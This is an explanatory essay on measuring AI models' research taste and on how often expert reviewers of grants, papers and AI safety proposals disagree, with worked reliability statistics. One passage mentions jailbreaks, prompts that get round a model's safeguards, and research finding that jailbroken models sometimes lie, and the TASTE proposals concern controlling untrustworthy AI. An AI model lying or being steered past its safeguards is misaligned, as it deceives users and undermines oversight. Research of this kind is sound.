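# Why expert researchers disagree about which research to pursue, and how to report human baselines as distributions

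## What research taste and a human baseline are

Research taste is the ability to judge, before the results are in, which problems, directions and experiments are worth pursuing. Scientists use it whenever they choose a project, referee a grant application or talk a student out of an idea. Researchers have recently begun to measure it in AI systems too, because a system that chose experiments well would speed up research, including research on AI. They usually give a model and some human experts the same task and compare the results. They generally report the experts' results, called the human baseline, as a single number.

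In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten expert researchers scored 77% on a set of paired proposals for AI safety research, where chance is 50% and the best model scored 60%. Yet the same experts' preferences agreed 53% of the time when they first rated the proposals, before any discussion or filtering of the ratings. A reader told that a model falls short of "the human level" therefore has good reason to ask which humans set that level and how much they disagreed.

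### Where taste begins and ends

Papers divide research taste in different ways. *TastyBench* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2025), an early attempt at a benchmark, splits it into strategic and tactical taste. Strategic taste is choosing what to work on, which includes noticing that an anomaly deserves a closer look and picking a problem that matters. Tactical taste is choosing how to work on it, which includes designing an experiment that distinguishes rival hypotheses and interpreting an ambiguous result. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) lists three parts: picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting results. The first is strategic and the other two are tactical. But *TasteVal* gives every participant a fixed problem, so it measures only tactical taste. Someone can design excellent experiments for an unimportant question, and *TastyBench* lists the relation between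 the two kinds of taste among its open questions.

Execution skill is the ability most easily confused with taste. Jaffe and Sherburn separate the two by having each participant, human or model, describe experiments in words, while one fixed coding agent writes and runs all the code. When an experiment fails, it can be hard to tell whether the idea or the implementation was bad. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had two AI models carry out experiments that other models had proposed. The models auditing the results judged 18% of one implementer's experiments unsound and 3% of the other's. The two worked on different experiments, which may explain some of the gap, but a proposer assigned the weaker implementer would still have appeared to have worse taste.

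Forecasting accuracy is also distinct from research taste. It helps, because a researcher who can foresee a result need not spend money finding it out, and Jaffe and Sherburn test it separately by asking models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. But a researcher with terrible taste could still earn a perfect forecasting record by proposing only experiments with obvious outcomes. A case from Kanke shows how hard it can be to separate the two. Four of the AI agents in that study, working from the same paper, tested whether a model's own prediction errors harm its output more than random errors of the same size. The reviewers read all four results as support for the idea. Three agents had defined success as a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had required 8 points and failed. A scorer who counted passes would mark down the fourth agent for setting a stricter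 test of much the same good idea.

Mere preference is the last of the neighbouring concepts and the hardest to separate from taste. Two researchers might agree that one project has a one in ten chance of settling an important question and another has a nine in ten chance of settling a minor one, but choose differently. Neither has a fact wrong, and it is unclear whether either has better taste. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that taste is more than liking. It cites Hume, who thought a standard of taste could emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges, and Kant, for whom taste involves considering how others would judge. This approach works well when qualified judges converge, but if they still disagree after sharing everything they know, a majority verdict may only reflect what the majority happens to care about.

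### How researchers score taste

The most direct way to score taste is to measure agreement with experts. Baig and colleagues show a model two proposals and mark it right if it prefers the one that an experienced researcher preferred. The researcher's choice is the gold label, the answer counted as correct. This method works for questions that no experiment will settle for years, which include much of AI safety. But it can't show whether the experts were right, and a model with better judgement would lose points where it disagreed with them.

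Others use real outcomes, either waiting for them or looking back at past ones. Mahajan and colleagues used citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gathers citations. They took 200 papers from early 2024 with at least 20 citations each, kept the 38 on reinforcement learning methods for mathematics, coding and reasoning, and fitted a straight line to each paper's citation count over its first 15 months. Models then read a summary of each paper's idea and chose between pairs, and the researchers compared the ranking implied by these choices with the ranking by citation velocity. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, all released in 2025, did about equally badly.

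Tong and colleagues worked on a far larger scale. Their benchmark, SciJudgeBench, rests on 720,341 pairs of papers drawn from 2.1 million, each pair matched by field and date. Their definition is explicit. If a paper *p* receives *c*ₜ(*p*) new citations in year *t*, its impact is the sum of the citations it can expect over all years:

*I*(*p*) = E[*c*₁(*p*)] + E[*c*₂(*p*)] + E[*c*₃(*p*)] + …

A judge's ability is then the share of pairs in which it picks the paper with the larger *I*. In practice, the labels come from citation counts so far. To get a pair right, a model must pick the correct paper in both presentation orders, so independent coin flips would score 25% rather than 50%. A 30-billion-parameter model trained for the task scored 82.7%, and GPT-5.4 Thinking, without that training, scored 81.6%.

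These two results probably don't contradict each other. Tong and colleagues paired papers where one had significantly more citations than the other, while Mahajan and colleagues asked for a ranking of 38 papers on one narrow subject that had all done reasonably well. Telling a very successful paper from an ordinary one is easier than ranking successful papers. The two studies also used models of different generations.

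Citations are a flawed measure of taste. They favour famous authors and laboratories with a lot of computing power, they arrive late for some important work, and they exist only for finished and published projects. To check the first flaw, Tong and colleagues compared papers linked to the same faculty member and, separately, papers matched on topic. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points, so fame cannot explain all of the improvement. No similar check can make up for the missing projects. Mahajan and colleagues point out that a test built from published papers does not show whether a model can recognise an idea that will fail.

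Experimental results are a cleaner outcome measure than citations because they don't depend on anyone's opinion. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected 1,585 pairs of ideas from conference papers and asked which idea in each pair performed better on a set of benchmarks. Their system answered correctly 64.4% of the time in natural language processing, well ahead of the human experts they recruited. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built a similar set of 11,488 pairs from 724 public leaderboards. Neither dataset tests whether a benchmark was worth improving on, which is the strategic half of taste.

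*IdeaTaste* (2026) scores models' research proposals by how closely they match the papers a research community later published. Models wrote more than 90,000 proposals from literature up to 2025, and the score compares these with papers from 2026. Blinded expert reviewers rated the AI proposals lowest when no human paper shared their ideas. This is some evidence against the objection that the score gives low marks to good directions everyone else overlooked.

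A quite different approach treats taste as efficiency. Jaffe and Sherburn give each participant the same research problem and 40 hours on one H100, a high-end Nvidia chip, and track how quickly the score climbs. Their compute multiplier is a ratio:

compute multiplier = compute the expert baseline needs to reach a score ÷ compute the model needs to reach the same score

The expert baseline is the best of at least two people who tried the task. If that expert takes 20 hours to reach some score and the model takes 10, the multiplier is 2. The two runs seldom end at the same score, so the multiplier compares how long each took to reach the lower of the two final scores. A second ratio compares the final scores themselves and ignores speed. The best models' multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, while their second ratio doubles every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration.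 Both ratios come from the same runs, so how fast taste seems to be improving depends heavily on which ratio one uses.

The efficiency measure needs a clear target, and research outside a benchmark rarely comes with a scoring rule. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of their tasks, two models' multipliers fell by half or slightly more, though neither drop was statistically significant with so few tasks.

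Finally, other models can act as the judges. Kanke gave six models seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper, each model worked once alone and once as a team of copies, and each time proposed five small experiments, forecast their outcomes and ranked the experiments. Separate models then attempted all 415 experiments, including those ranked last, and others, acting as auditors, judged 194 of them sound, valuable and new. The experiment that a model or team ranked first was also the auditors' top choice in 38% of cases, compared with 20% expected from a random pick. This is weak evidence of taste, because choosing whichever experiment was written down first did about as well.

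An advantage of this design is that it tests bad ideas as well as good ones, which published papers do not allow. But it uses no human opinion at any stage. The auditors judged value after seeing the outcomes, and two of the three were models that were also under test. Agents' rankings agreed more with judges from their own provider than with judges from others, so the scores may partly reward a style shared by models from the same provider.

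### Human baselines, and the people they stand for

A human baseline is a measured human result on a task, used for comparison with a model's result on the same task. Its reference group is the population it is meant to represent, such as working AI safety researchers or machine learning researchers at leading companies. The participants are only a sample of that group, and sometimes an unrepresentative one. Baig and colleagues recruited people with between six months and four years of safety experience from a fellowship programme and an independent research centre, and warn that the participants' views may not be representative of the field. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 people who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Both groups can fairly be called experts, but a model that matched one would not necessarily match the other.

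Neither Kanke nor Mahajan and colleagues have a human baseline, as both acknowledge, and this limits what they can conclude. Mahajan and colleagues were confident that the models they tried did not have superhuman taste, because even the best scores were low. But they also concede that nobody knows whether humans are good at predicting citation velocity. If experts score near zero on the task, even a model with a low score could be superhuman.

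When several people have done the task, different summaries of their results measure different things. Suppose five researchers each judge 100 pairs of ideas for which later experiments settled the right answer, and they get 54, 58, 62, 66 and 80 right.

The mean is the total divided by the number of people: 320 ÷ 5 = 64. The median is the middle score, 62. The median is lower because one person's outstanding score raises the mean without changing the median.

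The standard deviation measures how much the individuals differ from one another. Their distances from the mean are −10, −6, −2, 2 and 16, and the squares of these distances add up to 400. Dividing by 4, one less than the number of people, gives 100. The standard deviation is the square root of that, 10 points.

The standard error instead describes how far the mean would typically move if one recruited a different five people from the same group. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people, so 10 ÷ √5, or about 4.5 points.

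The standard error and the standard deviation are easy to confuse, and the mistake matters more as studies grow. If a study recruits 500 researchers instead of five, the standard error falls to about 0.4, so the mean is known almost exactly. The standard deviation stays near 10 because the researchers still differ as much as before. Suppose a model scores 70 and the researchers' scores follow a bell curve around 64. The model clearly beats the average researcher, but about 27% of researchers still beat the model. A narrow error bar around the human mean would not show that overlap.

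All of this assumes an answer key. Without one, we can only measure how well raters agree about the items they judge. The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of pairs in which two raters prefer the same item. Cohen's kappa, for two raters, is their agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, so 70% agreement where chance gives 50% is a kappa of 0.4. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger panels. For numerical scores, the intraclass correlation is the share of the total variance (the square of the standard deviation) that comes from real differences between the items. The rest comes from the raters and from noise.

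## How far experts disagree about which research is worth doing

Experts who judge the same research independently agree more often than coin flips would, but usually not by much. Most of the evidence comes from funders and conferences, which routinely ask several people to score one proposal or paper. Studies report agreement in different units, so it helps to have a way of converting them. If scores follow a bell curve and one reviewer's score has reliability *r*, two reviewers prefer the same item of a random pair at this rate, with the angle in radians:

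agreement rate = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*) ÷ π

Two reviewers agree on which of two proposals is better 50% of the time if their ratings have a reliability of 0, and 100% of the time if the reliability is 1. Grant reviewers achieve a reliability of roughly 0.3, so two of them agree on 60% of pairs and disagree on the other 40%.

### Grant proposals

Grant review closely resembles choosing a research direction, because reviewers must judge work that nobody has done yet. Jonathan Cole, Stephen Cole and Gary Simon published the best-known test in *Science* in 1981. They took 150 proposals, 50 each from chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics, of which the US National Science Foundation (NSF) had recently funded half and rejected half. They sent every proposal to new reviewers and ranked the proposals by their new average scores. The new ranking would have reversed the NSF's decision in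 25% of cases. Two unrelated rankings would have differed on 50%, so the team concluded that whether a proposal was funded depended about half on the proposal and its author and half on which reviewers happened to be chosen.

In a 1985 critique, the psychologist Stevan Harnad thought this was far too dramatic. The old and new average scores correlated at 0.60, 0.66 and 0.62 in the three fields, and he argued that counting "reversals" added nothing to those correlations. He appears to be right, because if scores follow a bell curve, correlations of that size would put 27% to 30% of proposals on different sides of the median. He also pointed out that NSF officials never choose from a set of proposals of which exactly half deserve funding. They read the reviewers' comments as well as the scores, and in economics they consulted a panel that the study did not recreate. The 25% is therefore a fair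 measure of how far two sets of average scores differed, but a poor estimate of how many real funding decisions would have changed.

He added that more reviewers would have brought the two averages closer together. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the size of the effect. If one reviewer's score has reliability *r*, the average of *n* reviewers has reliability

*nr* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Each proposal had close to four reviewers, so the correlation of 0.62 in solid-state physics implies that a single reviewer's reliability was about 0.29, which corresponds to an agreement rate of 59%.

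Other funders' reviewers agree about as little. *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants* (Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel, 2012) analysed 23,414 ratings of 8,329 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund and found a reliability of 0.26 for a single reviewer. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, a 2018 review, cites reliabilities of 0.21 for the humanities and social sciences, 0.19 for the sciences and about 0.23 for medical research. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) calculates that, at the reliabilities in earlier studies, a funder would need 6 to 15 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability.

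Hesselberg and colleagues' own data cover 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. The researchers report average intraclass correlations of 0.50 to 0.65 and call them moderate. These figures may overstate how well individual reviewers agree, because the average of four reviewers' scores can have a reliability of 0.58 even if each reviewer has the Austrian reliability of 0.26.

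Some studies do find high agreement. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework* examined a European fellowship scheme in which three experts usually assessed each proposal, and reported very high agreement even before the experts conferred. The proposals were generally of high quality, which may partly explain this result. If reviewers give every proposal a high mark, their marks will be close together even if they can't tell the better proposals from the worse.

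Bartoš and Martinková (2022), in *Assessing Quality of Selection Procedures*, show that when scores follow a bell curve, the share of wrong selections depends only on the reliability of the scores and the fraction of applicants selected. In a sample of 2,076 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 2014 to 2016, reliability was 0.34 for one reviewer and 0.61 for the average of three. If a funder chose the top 20% using one such reviewer's scores, about half of the selected applications would not be in the true top 20%. With three reviewers, the share would be about 37%. Both figures are minimums, because the calculation ignores mistakes that all reviewers share.

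*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) reports the lowest well-known figure for agreement among reviewers. The study recreated the NIH review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications, and found no agreement about quality in either the scores or the written critiques. Reviewers also had no shared way of turning critiques into scores, so people who listed the same number of strengths and weaknesses gave different scores.

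The reviewers in this project also met in panels, several of which scored the same applications. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Before the meetings, alpha among individual reviewers was 0.08. Discussion raised it to 0.67 within panels but did not bring the panels closer to one another, with alpha between panels ending at −0.05. One panel's consensus is therefore weak evidence that a second panel would agree.

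### Finished papers

Reviewers of papers agree only slightly more, even though their task is easier in one respect because the results are already in. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) pooled 70 estimates from 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The mean reliability was 0.34, equivalent to agreement on 61% of pairs. The mean Cohen's kappa was 0.17, so reviewers achieved about a sixth of the possible agreement beyond chance.

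NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has twice tested how often whole committees agree. In 2014 the organisers, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, had two independent committees decide on the same 166 submissions. Both committees accepted 22 papers, both rejected 101, and they split on the other 43, or 26%. Committees that accepted papers at random at the same rates would have split on about 39%. The resulting kappa is 0.33, about double the average for journal reviewers. Committees should agree more than individual reviewers do, since each combines several reviews and a discussion. Even so, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

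Alina Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 submissions. The committees disagreed on 23% of them, and a rerun would again have changed about half of the accepted papers. The field had grown enormously in seven years, but its reviewing had not become clearly better or worse. Their analysis also suggested that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary decisions, because it would have to choose among papers that reviewers find harder to tell apart.

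### Research ideas

In a 2024 study of whether language models can produce novel research ideas, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto recruited more than 100 natural language processing researchers to write ideas or review them blind. To check the reviewers' consistency, they randomly split each idea's reviewers into two groups, took the ideas that one group placed in the top and bottom quarters, and measured how often the other group put them on the same side. The groups agreed 56% of the time, little better than the 50% expected by chance, even though leaving out the middling ideas should make agreement easier. The same calculation gave 66% for papers at NeurIPS 2021 and 72% for papers at ICLR 2024, both machine learning conferences. Some of the gap between ideas and papers is probably because ideas have no results to judge, though conference submissions may also vary more in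 quality.

*TASTE* studied the same problem in AI safety. Baig and colleagues started with 93 project proposals that full-time researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had written for a fellowship programme. The proposals concerned keeping untrustworthy AI systems under control, building deliberately misaligned models to study, and supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. For each proposal, Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, wrote a question that might have prompted it. The researchers added questions of their own, and ended up with 45 prompts. For each prompt, the model wrote 80 new proposals, an AI grader cut these to 20, and an AI agent chose three, taking suggestions from a human about variety. The resulting 135 proposals were a few hundred words each, and each set out a problem, research questions, a deliverable and an approach.

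Four of the ten raters judged the proposals for each prompt. They were to imagine themselves as mentors choosing projects for two fellows with four months and a modest computing budget. Each rater saw a prompt's three proposals side by side and scored each from 1, typical of a language model, to 5, the standard of an experienced full-time researcher. They also stated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They had 90 minutes for each batch of five prompts, or six minutes per proposal. The four then split into two pairs, and each pair spent an hour per batch discussing its disagreements before revising its scores.

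Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each rater's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, leaving out ties. The 53% agreement rate before discussion comes from 370 comparisons. Sampling error would be about 5 percentage points either way even if every comparison were independent, so this result is indistinguishable from chance. Agreement was somewhat higher, at 59%, for preferences that raters held with strong confidence. Individual raters' rates ranged from 45% to 61%, so the low average was not due to one or two unusual raters.

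Discussion did not bring the two pairs of raters closer together, just as it had not for the NIH panels. Afterwards, the pairs agreed 49% of the time across all levels of confidence. Agreement rose only for preferences that raters held with strong confidence after discussion, and Baig and colleagues used those preferences to build the final benchmark.

The main results, put on one scale, show how low the starting figure was. Baig and colleagues measured the agreement rate directly, and the reliability in their row is calculated from it with the formula above. In the other rows, the agreement rate is calculated from the reliability.

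| What the reviewers judged | Reliability of one reviewer | Agreement rate on a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Journal manuscripts (Bornmann and colleagues) | 0.34 | 61% |
| NSF proposals in solid-state physics (Cole, Cole and Simon) | 0.29 | 59% |
| Austrian Science Fund proposals (Mutz and colleagues) | 0.26 | 58% |
| NIH proposals before discussion (Carnes and Pier) | 0.08 | 53% |
| AI safety proposals before discussion (Baig and colleagues) | 0.09 | 53% |

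### Why screening lowers agreement

The two lowest figures in the table come from proposals that had already passed a screen. The NIH had funded all 25 of its applications, some after revision, and AI models had picked the AI safety proposals from a much larger pool. Screening removes the weak items that judges would easily have agreed on, so they have to choose among items of similar quality. Statisticians call this restriction of range, and it can make agreement look very low even when the judges are good.

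Suppose 80 proposals vary in true quality with a variance of 100, and each judge makes errors that also have a variance of 100. Reliability is 100 ÷ 200, or 0.5, and two judges agree on which proposal is better in 67% of pairs. Now suppose a perfect screener keeps only the best three. If quality follows a bell curve, the variance in quality among those three is only about 12. The judges' errors still have a variance of 100, so reliability falls to 12 ÷ 112, or 0.11, and the agreement rate drops to 53%.

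That is exactly the agreement rate in *TASTE*, which also kept three proposals out of 80, but the match makes its screening look better than it probably was. The AI grader was surely not perfect, and the agent that made the last cut was looking for variety as well as quality. Models later tested on *TASTE* could barely predict these experts' preferences. Such a model might still throw out bad proposals, but it probably leaves more variation among those it keeps than a perfect screener would.

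Other evidence from the same project is mixed. Of the 1,071 overall scores that raters gave, before and after discussion, 72% were a 2 or a 3, which suggests they saw few proposals as clearly good or clearly bad. But Baig and colleagues also ran a side study in which people compared the screened proposals with rewritten human ones, and with proposals that the same model wrote without the elaborate prompting and screening. Agreement was still around 50% despite the wider range of sources, although the researchers had made the proposals similar in style, which may have hidden some real differences. These raters also had no discussion stage.

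The sample of 2,076 NIH applications included unfunded ones, so it allows a firmer estimate of how much restriction of range lowers reliability. When statisticians kept only the top-scoring applications, one reviewer's reliability fell from 0.34 almost to zero once the group was smaller than about 70% of the total. This overstates the effect, because they chose the top group using the same scores whose reliability they then measured. If three reviewers instead choose the top 18% of applications and new reviewers of the same quality score them, reliability should fall from 0.34 to about 0.21. Pier and colleagues' estimate was zero, and the upper limit of its 95% confidence interval was 0.14. Restriction of range therefore explains a good part of their result but probably not all of it. A later experiment, in which 412 scientists each reviewed three of 48 NIH proposals, supports this conclusion,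 because agreement was still low even though half of the proposals had failed to win funding.

The low figures cannot show that experts lack judgement in general, but they are still relevant. A researcher deciding what to do next has usually already ruled out the silly ideas and is choosing among the rest, on which experts agree least.

### Clear rejects and borderline work

The usual evidence that reviewers agree about bad submissions and argue about the rest is weaker than it looks, although people who have sat on committees often report this pattern. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81% to 82% of the poorer applications but only 33% to 35% of the best ones. Yet the gaps between the two reviewers' scores were larger for the poorer applications.

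The position of the funding line explains much of the contradiction. Applications counted as fundable if they scored below 2 on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Two reviewers who give a weak application a 3 and a 4 agree that it should fail, while two who give a strong one a 1 and a 2 disagree about funding it, although the scores are one point apart in both cases.

The NeurIPS results also need correcting for chance agreement. In 2014, when one committee rejected a paper, the other rejected it 82% of the time, but when one accepted a paper, the other accepted it only 51% of the time. The committees rejected 74% of papers overall, so if they had decided at random at the same rates, they would still have agreed on 74% of rejections and 26% of acceptances. Most of their agreement on rejections is therefore due to how common rejection was.

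Two other results do support the committee members' impression. Cortes and Lawrence followed the 2014 papers for seven years and found that reviewers' scores were correlated with later citations among the rejected papers but not among the accepted ones. In the NIH scores, reliability rose above zero once the sample included about the bottom 45% of applications, but a sample starting from the top had to include about 70%. Citations are a flawed measure of quality, and the NIH comparison shares the problem of selecting applications by the same scores it measures. Still, both results suggest that reviewers are better at spotting weak work than at ranking strong work. The same people would therefore score higher on a benchmark made of clear contrasts than on one made of close calls.

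### What the experts disagreed about

Scores can show how much reviewers differ but seldom why. Hesselberg and colleagues looked for the sources of disagreement by analysing how far each review lay from the average for its application. Stable tendencies of individual reviewers accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in these distances, and differences between applications accounted for 24.1%. Another 55.2% was unexplained. The 3.1% figure suggests that few reviewers are habitual outliers, but the unexplained variation could reflect carelessness, lasting differences of opinion, or both.

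The recorded discussions in *TASTE* are more informative, because the raters had to explain their reasoning. Baig and colleagues had Fable 5, a language model from Anthropic, summarise the disagreements in the transcripts. An agent running the same model listed causes from the summaries, and the model then assigned each of 129 disagreements to one primary cause. The last column of the table below sorts those causes into error, knowledge and values.

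| Primary cause of the disagreement | Share | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| One rater misread the proposal | 17% | Error |
| Both raters found the text confusing | 6% | Error |
| It was unclear how well the proposals answered the prompt | 5% | Error |
| One rater did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% | Knowledge |
| The raters had different empirical expectations | 23% | Knowledge |
| The raters judged or weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently | 21% | Values |
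| Other | 19% | Unsorted |

In this sorting, error accounts for 28% of the disagreements, knowledge for 32% and values for 21%. The differences are too small to rank the three confidently. The same model wrote the summaries, devised the categories and sorted the cases, so a misunderstanding in the summaries could carry through to the sorting. The shares also count disagreements that came up in conversation, and people may find it easier to say that they misread a paragraph than to say that they care less about a problem than their colleague does.

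The error group is the easiest to defend, because nobody's considered view of a project should depend on having misread it. Confusing text is the writer's fault rather than the rater's, but it also causes differences that clearer writing would remove. Disagreements about the prompt belong in this group because the instructions told raters to focus on the proposals themselves rather than on how well they answered the question.

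The knowledge group includes both gaps in what raters have read and differences in their empirical expectations. A rater who has missed an important paper can read it. But raters may also disagree about whether a technique will carry over to new settings or how future AI systems will behave, and the evidence to settle these questions may not exist yet. These are still disagreements about facts, but they could persist even if the raters shared everything they know.

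The values group is the most mixed. Its disagreements about tractability include some over how likely a project is to succeed, which is a factual question, and some over how much a high chance of success should count. The true share of value disagreements could be well below 21%, or higher if some are among the 19% that the model could not classify.

In one recorded case, two raters disagreed partly because they had read different papers and partly because they differed on how much novelty should count, though the coding scheme allowed only one primary cause. They were comparing proposals about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. One rater preferred the simplest proposal, which would check directly whether jailbreaks leave detectable traces, because she thought this was a necessary first step. She also said she had not seen relevant papers. Her partner thought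 the idea too obvious and preferred another, citing research which found that jailbroken models sometimes lie. After they talked it over, she scored the two proposals equally but still ranked her favourite first, and he kept his slightly ahead.

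## Disagreement that is error

Some disagreements among experts would disappear if they read more carefully, used the scoring scale in the same way or came back to the task on another day. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this unwanted variation noise in their 2021 book of that name. They distinguish it from bias, which pushes judgements in a consistent direction. Low noise does not guarantee good judgement, because reviewers who all overrate proposals from famous laboratories will agree with one another and still be wrong.

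The book divides noise into three kinds. Severity, which it calls level noise, is a rater's tendency to score everything higher or lower than other raters do. A pattern difference exists when raters consistently give their high scores to different items. Hesselberg and colleagues give the example of one reviewer who is consistently tougher on quantitative proposals and another who is tougher on qualitative ones. Occasion noise is variation in one rater's judgement of the same item at different times.

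### Splitting a score into its parts

Statisticians separate these kinds of noise by treating each score as a sum:

score = overall mean + item effect + rater effect + rater-by-item effect + residual

The item effect is how far above or below average raters in general place a proposal. It includes any bias they share, so it is not quite the same as true quality. The rater effect is severity, the rater-by-item effect is the pattern difference, and the residual is occasion noise and anything else left over. If these parts are independent, their variances add to the total variance, and the reliability of one rater's score is the item variance divided by that total.

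Suppose three raters score three proposals out of 10.

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal A | 8 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Proposal B | 6 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Proposal C | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Average | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The overall mean is 5. The item effects are the proposals' averages minus 5, so +1, +1 and −2. The rater effects are the raters' averages minus 5, so +1, −1 and 0. For Rater 1 and Proposal A, these effects predict a score of 5 + 1 + 1 = 7. The actual score is 8, which leaves +1 unexplained. The same subtraction for every score gives:

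| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal A | +1 | +1 | −2 |
| Proposal B | −1 | −1 | +2 |
| Proposal C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rater 1 scores every proposal two points higher than Rater 2 does, but both rank the proposals A, B, C. They differ only in severity, so their disagreement disappears if they rank the proposals instead of scoring them. Rater 3 is of average severity but ranks B first, and correcting for severity would not change that.

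The nine scores' squared distances from 5 add up to 36. Differences between proposals account for half of this variation (18), severity for a sixth (6) and the leftovers for a third (12). Estimating these shares for raters in general would take far more data than this small table.

*TASTE* measures agreement by comparing which proposals raters preferred, and a rater's overall severity doesn't affect that comparison. A mix of harsh and lenient raters therefore cannot explain why the experts agreed only 53% of the time.

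### Judging the same proposal twice

The leftovers in the second table could be pattern differences, occasion noise or both. If Rater 3 came back two weeks later and gave Proposal B a 6 instead of an 8, some of the enthusiasm for B would have been temporary. Separating occasion noise from pattern differences requires the same rater to judge the same item twice, with no new information in between. The revised scores in *TASTE* can't separate the two, because the raters discussed the proposals before revising them.

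Schmaling and Gallo (2024), in *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, ran a repeat test of this kind and found no earlier one for grant reviewers. They asked 605 experienced reviewers to each score short summaries of two invented NIH proposals, one outstanding and one with a risky approach, a risky investigator or both. Two weeks later, 83 of the reviewers scored the same summaries again. The second form gave the scale's verbal labels without the numbers, to make reviewers less likely to repeat a remembered score.

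The researchers calculated an intraclass correlation between the two sessions for each summary. Since each calculation covered reviewers who had judged the same text, the correlation shows how much of the variation between them was stable. The correlation for the outstanding proposal's overall score was 0.61, which suggests that about 39% of the variation between reviewers was occasion noise. It was 0.53 for the proposal with a risky investigator, 0.00 for the one with a risky approach and 0.62 for the one with both risks. The zero comes from only 26 people, so the true figure could easily be 0.3.

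The other three figures suggest that roughly two-fifths to a half of the apparent disagreement about a proposal may come from individual reviewers answering differently on different occasions. This is only a rough guide to occasion noise in full reviews. The reviewers read summaries, which leave less to misread or overlook than a full proposal. The new form may have changed some answers, and remembering the first session may have made others more consistent.

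### How much of a score comes from the judge

Most studies have only one score from each rater for each item, so they can estimate severity but can't separate pattern differences from occasion noise. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, fitted a model that split the variance in about 6,000 scores from the 2014 NeurIPS conference into three parts. Papers accounted for 46% of the variance (1.28), reviewers' severity for 9% (0.24) and everything else for 46% (1.27).

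Correcting for severity would raise a single reviewer's reliability only from 0.46 to 0.50. The unreliability that remains is large enough to explain much of the disagreement between the conference's two committees. When Cortes and Lawrence simulated committees with three reviewers per paper, the second committee accepted about 63% of the papers that the first had accepted. The real figure was about 50%, with a standard error of around 8 percentage points.

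Severity matters even less in the Norwegian grant reviews, where Hesselberg and colleagues calculate that removing every reviewer's leniency or strictness would reduce average disagreement by only about 1.5%. But severity may also vary between communities. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) compares how papers with the same scores fared in different areas of machine learning, and concludes that the meaning of a score depends on the area. Correcting for each rater's severity may therefore miss severity that a whole subfield shares.

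The largest study to divide up research ratings in this way found a much bigger role for judges. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (Ward, Jones and Bornmann, 2026) analysed ratings from H1 Connect, where invited specialists recommend published biomedical papers and rate them Good, Very Good or Exceptional. The data contain 239,521 ratings of 193,128 papers by 12,649 judges. In the simplest model, differences in judges' severity accounted for 26% of the variance in ratings, and differences between papers accounted for 18%.

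Ward and colleagues then looked for pattern differences. Judges can tag a paper as, for example, a new finding, a technical advance or good for teaching. The researchers condensed these tags into six factors and let each factor raise or lower a judge's ratings by an amount specific to that judge, called a judge-specific slope. A judge with a steep slope for technical advances rates them much higher than other papers. In this fuller model, severity accounted for 11.5% of the variance and the slopes for 49.5%, a total of 61%, while papers and journals together accounted for 7%. The directional biases the researchers measured, such as those related to gender and country, explained less than 1%.

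H1 Connect collects papers that its members chose to recommend, and the lowest rating is Good, so poor papers are mostly missing. This restriction of range makes the 7% lower than it would be for a full range of papers, as Ward and colleagues acknowledge, so it is not a general estimate of how much quality matters in scientific judgement. The reduction could be large. If a perfect screen kept only the best tenth of the 2014 NeurIPS submissions, the papers' share of the variance would fall from 46% to about 13%, even if the reviewers judged exactly as before.

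The data also contain only about 1.24 ratings per paper, so at least three-quarters of the papers have just one. With a single rating, we can't tell whether the paper was good or the judge was generous, so the estimate of the papers' share depends on the minority with two or more ratings. This makes the 7% less certain but not necessarily too low. It could be too low for a different reason, which is that judges choose their own papers. A judge who recommends only breakthroughs and rates them all Exceptional will look lenient unless other judges rate the same papers.

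To check whether sparse data had distorted the result, the researchers repeated the analysis on about 76,000 ratings, keeping only papers with at least two judges who had each rated at least two papers. The share due to papers barely changed, although the share due to severity fell, so sparse data alone probably do not explain the 7%. But papers that attract two recommendations may be an even more select group, so this check does not remove the problem of restricted range.

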